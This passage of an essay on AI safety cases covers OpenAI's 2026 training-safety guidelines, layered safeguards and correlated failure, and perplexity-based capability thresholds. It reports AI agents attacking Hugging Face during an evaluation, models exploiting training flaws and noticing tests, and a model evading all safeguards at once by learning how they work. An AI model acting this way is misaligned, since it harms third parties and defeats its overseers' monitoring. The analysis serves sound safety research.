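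Watanabe proved the formula, but a developer who applied it to a language model would be relying on a heuristic. Like the formula for quadratic networks, it describes a Bayesian student, not one trained by gradient descent. Researchers also estimate λ for real networks by taking random samples near the trained weights, and they have no general guarantee that the estimate is accurate for large networks.

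Simon and colleagues make a broader argument for learning mechanics. They expect that governments will need to regulate AI in some form, and point out that a technology nobody can describe clearly is difficult to regulate. A theory that identified the important variables of a large model could help with oversight and control and support interpretability research. One of their stated goals is to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work".

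Learning mechanics doesn't fit this goal well so far, because it aims at average-case predictions. Even if those predictions were all correct, they could leave the 10^(−5) from the first example unexplained. The theory seems more useful for deciding where to test. If it wrongly predicts a dangerous change during training, researchers waste some tests. The risk is that a developer treats the lack of a predicted change as evidence that the system is safe.

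### What developers required in 2026

Developers have to make decisions about real systems before any of this research is finished. Some now want to use safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, but neither definition requires a theorem.

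OpenAI adopted the term after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation that summer. By August, OpenAI required its strictest security for work with its Astra models, and much of that work remained paused until it met the new standard. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run of a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

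OpenAI's guidelines for safer training cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend penalizing models that exploit flaws in their training tasks and tracking whether models notice that they are being tested. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report, describes the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissent with possible flaws in the safety case and a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

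None of these requirements depends on a formula or theorem about learning. Even the investigations into the causes of misaligned behavior are experimental. Researchers remove or resample part of the training process and look at what changes. Other documents don't depend on a formula or theorem either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's risk assessment to Californian and European law and to management standards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that the developer has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The requirement doesn't specify what kind of argument would be enough.

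The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises OpenAI's guidelines as a list of aspirations but doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is the reliance on listing risks. A developer can only list risks that somebody has thought of, just as physicists could only compare the saddle points they had thought of.

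OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and isolation from the internet.

This is sensible engineering, but estimating the combined risk requires an assumption about how independently the layers fail. Suppose each of four safeguards misses one dangerous action in 200. If their failures are independent, all four miss the same action with probability 6 × 10^(−10), which is within the tolerance. Now suppose that in one case out of 100,000 the model bypasses all four at once. The combined failure rate is then about 10^(−5), or 16,000 times higher. Each safeguard's own failure rate rises only from 0.5%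 to 0.501%, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which different programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. On a million test inputs, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is more reason to expect joint failures among AI safeguards when the model can work out how they operate. Better theory could help even without a full proof, for example by showing which safeguards share a weakness.

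OpenAI went further on November 30, proposing that developers agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, and measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text.

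Perplexity is an average, so rare behavior has almost no effect on it. If a model acts strangely on one token in a billion and each such token adds 20 to the loss, the average loss rises by only 2 × 10^(−8). Perplexity makes more sense as a measure of capability, and the physics-style theory of learning could be directly useful for predicting it. Before a training run, a developer could use scaling laws to predict whether the new model will cross a threshold, allowing a margin for error in extrapolating from small models.
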